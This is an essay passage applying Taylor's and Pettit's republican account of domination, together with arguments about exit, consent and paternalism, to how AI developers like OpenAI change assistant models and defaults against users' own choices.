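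In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) sets out Pettit's definition of domination, under which one agent dominates another if it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference includes manipulation as well as force. The test is therefore whether a developer could misread its users for gain without suffering for it, even if it never does. The deterrence threshold is one way to measure this impunity. If fewer users than the threshold would leave, the developer can profit from the misreading.

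Taylor argues that competitive markets remove a firm's power to act at will and with impunity. Supply and demand set the price, and a firm that overcharges its customers or underpays its workers loses them. He borrows Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a thousand customers is in some measure obliged to all of them but absolutely dependent on none.

Taylor also explains how a person can accept someone else's discretion and remain free. A diner who orders omakase lets a sushi chef decide what she will eat. Taylor thinks this doesn't subject her to arbitrary power as long as she expects to benefit, she can eat elsewhere, and the chef stays within limits they both understand, such as not serving her a burrito. People who ask an assistant an open question are in a similar position. They want it to decide how long the answer should be and what to leave out, and they would find it exhausting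 to be asked.

The market Taylor describes depends on an active government. He recommends strict antitrust enforcement, help with workers' moving costs, better information about other jobs and perhaps an unconditional basic income, because he regards ignorance and poverty as obstacles to leaving. His later book *Exit Left* also calls for the state to pay for people to escape dominating relationships. For AI assistants, the nearest equivalents would be portable data and public notice of changes to defaults.

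Other republicans reply that protection shouldn't depend on being able to leave. Taylor discusses Nien-hê Hsieh's argument that workers need a right to contest decisions without resigning. Taylor accepts such a right where competition isn't feasible, as may have been the case in a Montana town that depended on one copper company. But he wants it to remain an exception, because unions and regulators strong enough to protect people may come to dominate them.

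The warning about regulators is fair, but exit protects a user only by making her give something up. The people who loved GPT-4o wanted to keep it. They could leave ChatGPT in protest, but neither Anthropic nor Google offered GPT-4o. To protect a relationship she values, a user needs some say over it, such as notice of changes or a right to object.

Taylor's case also works better for prices than for preference models. He compares competitive prices to the rule of law because they are public and apply to everyone. But a user may be unable to see an assistant's view of what she wants, and the developer can change that view for her alone. If it does, the threat that other, well-informed users will leave won't protect her. Taylor also accepts that any degree of market power may allow some domination, so his argument is only partly reassuring in a market where two companies take about four-fifths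 of British spending.

### Agreeing to a service and agreeing to be overruled

A diner who orders omakase agrees to let the chef choose her fish. But if she tells him she doesn't eat shellfish and he serves her prawns because he is sure she will enjoy them, her original order doesn't excuse him. Similarly, someone who uses ChatGPT leaves many decisions to OpenAI, but not the ones she has made herself. When OpenAI shortened thinking time in January 2026, it could plausibly claim the right to adjust the standard setting, but not the Extended setting, which users had chosen themselves.

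People can agree in advance to be overruled. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Taylor, following Pettit, says that the sailors do not interfere with him arbitrarily, since they act on his own interests and ideas. Someone who merely keeps paying $20 a month has not specified when they should be overruled, how they should be restrained or which of their orders should be ignored, as Ulysses did.

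A developer without such an instruction may say that its users would agree if they thought about it calmly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and people often use it to justify paternalism, overriding someone's choice for her own good. Doctors reasonably rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would surely want to live. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The fact that someone would have agreed to an action may show that it was reasonable, but it doesn't show that she gave permission.

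When a developer claims that users would agree to something, its evidence is usually its own prediction of what they want. If that prediction is self-serving, so is the claim of consent, which therefore can't justify the prediction. A company that profits from one answer is badly placed to work out what users would prefer after full and calm deliberation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to do so.

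In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model. The affected users had agreed to use ChatGPT, but they had also selected GPT-4o, so their use of the service didn't authorise the switch. OpenAI could defend the switch without appealing to consent, by arguing that a person in danger needs a safe reply whichever model she has selected. That defence depends on the danger being real and the other model being safer, and it wouldn't justify switching models to save money.

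Unlike the surgeon, OpenAI could also have asked people who selected GPT-4o to decide, on an ordinary day, whether ChatGPT should switch models if they seemed to be in distress. Those who said yes would have given OpenAI permission to override their later wishes, as Ulysses gave his crew. The number who said no would have shown how far OpenAI's prediction about the rest was wrong.
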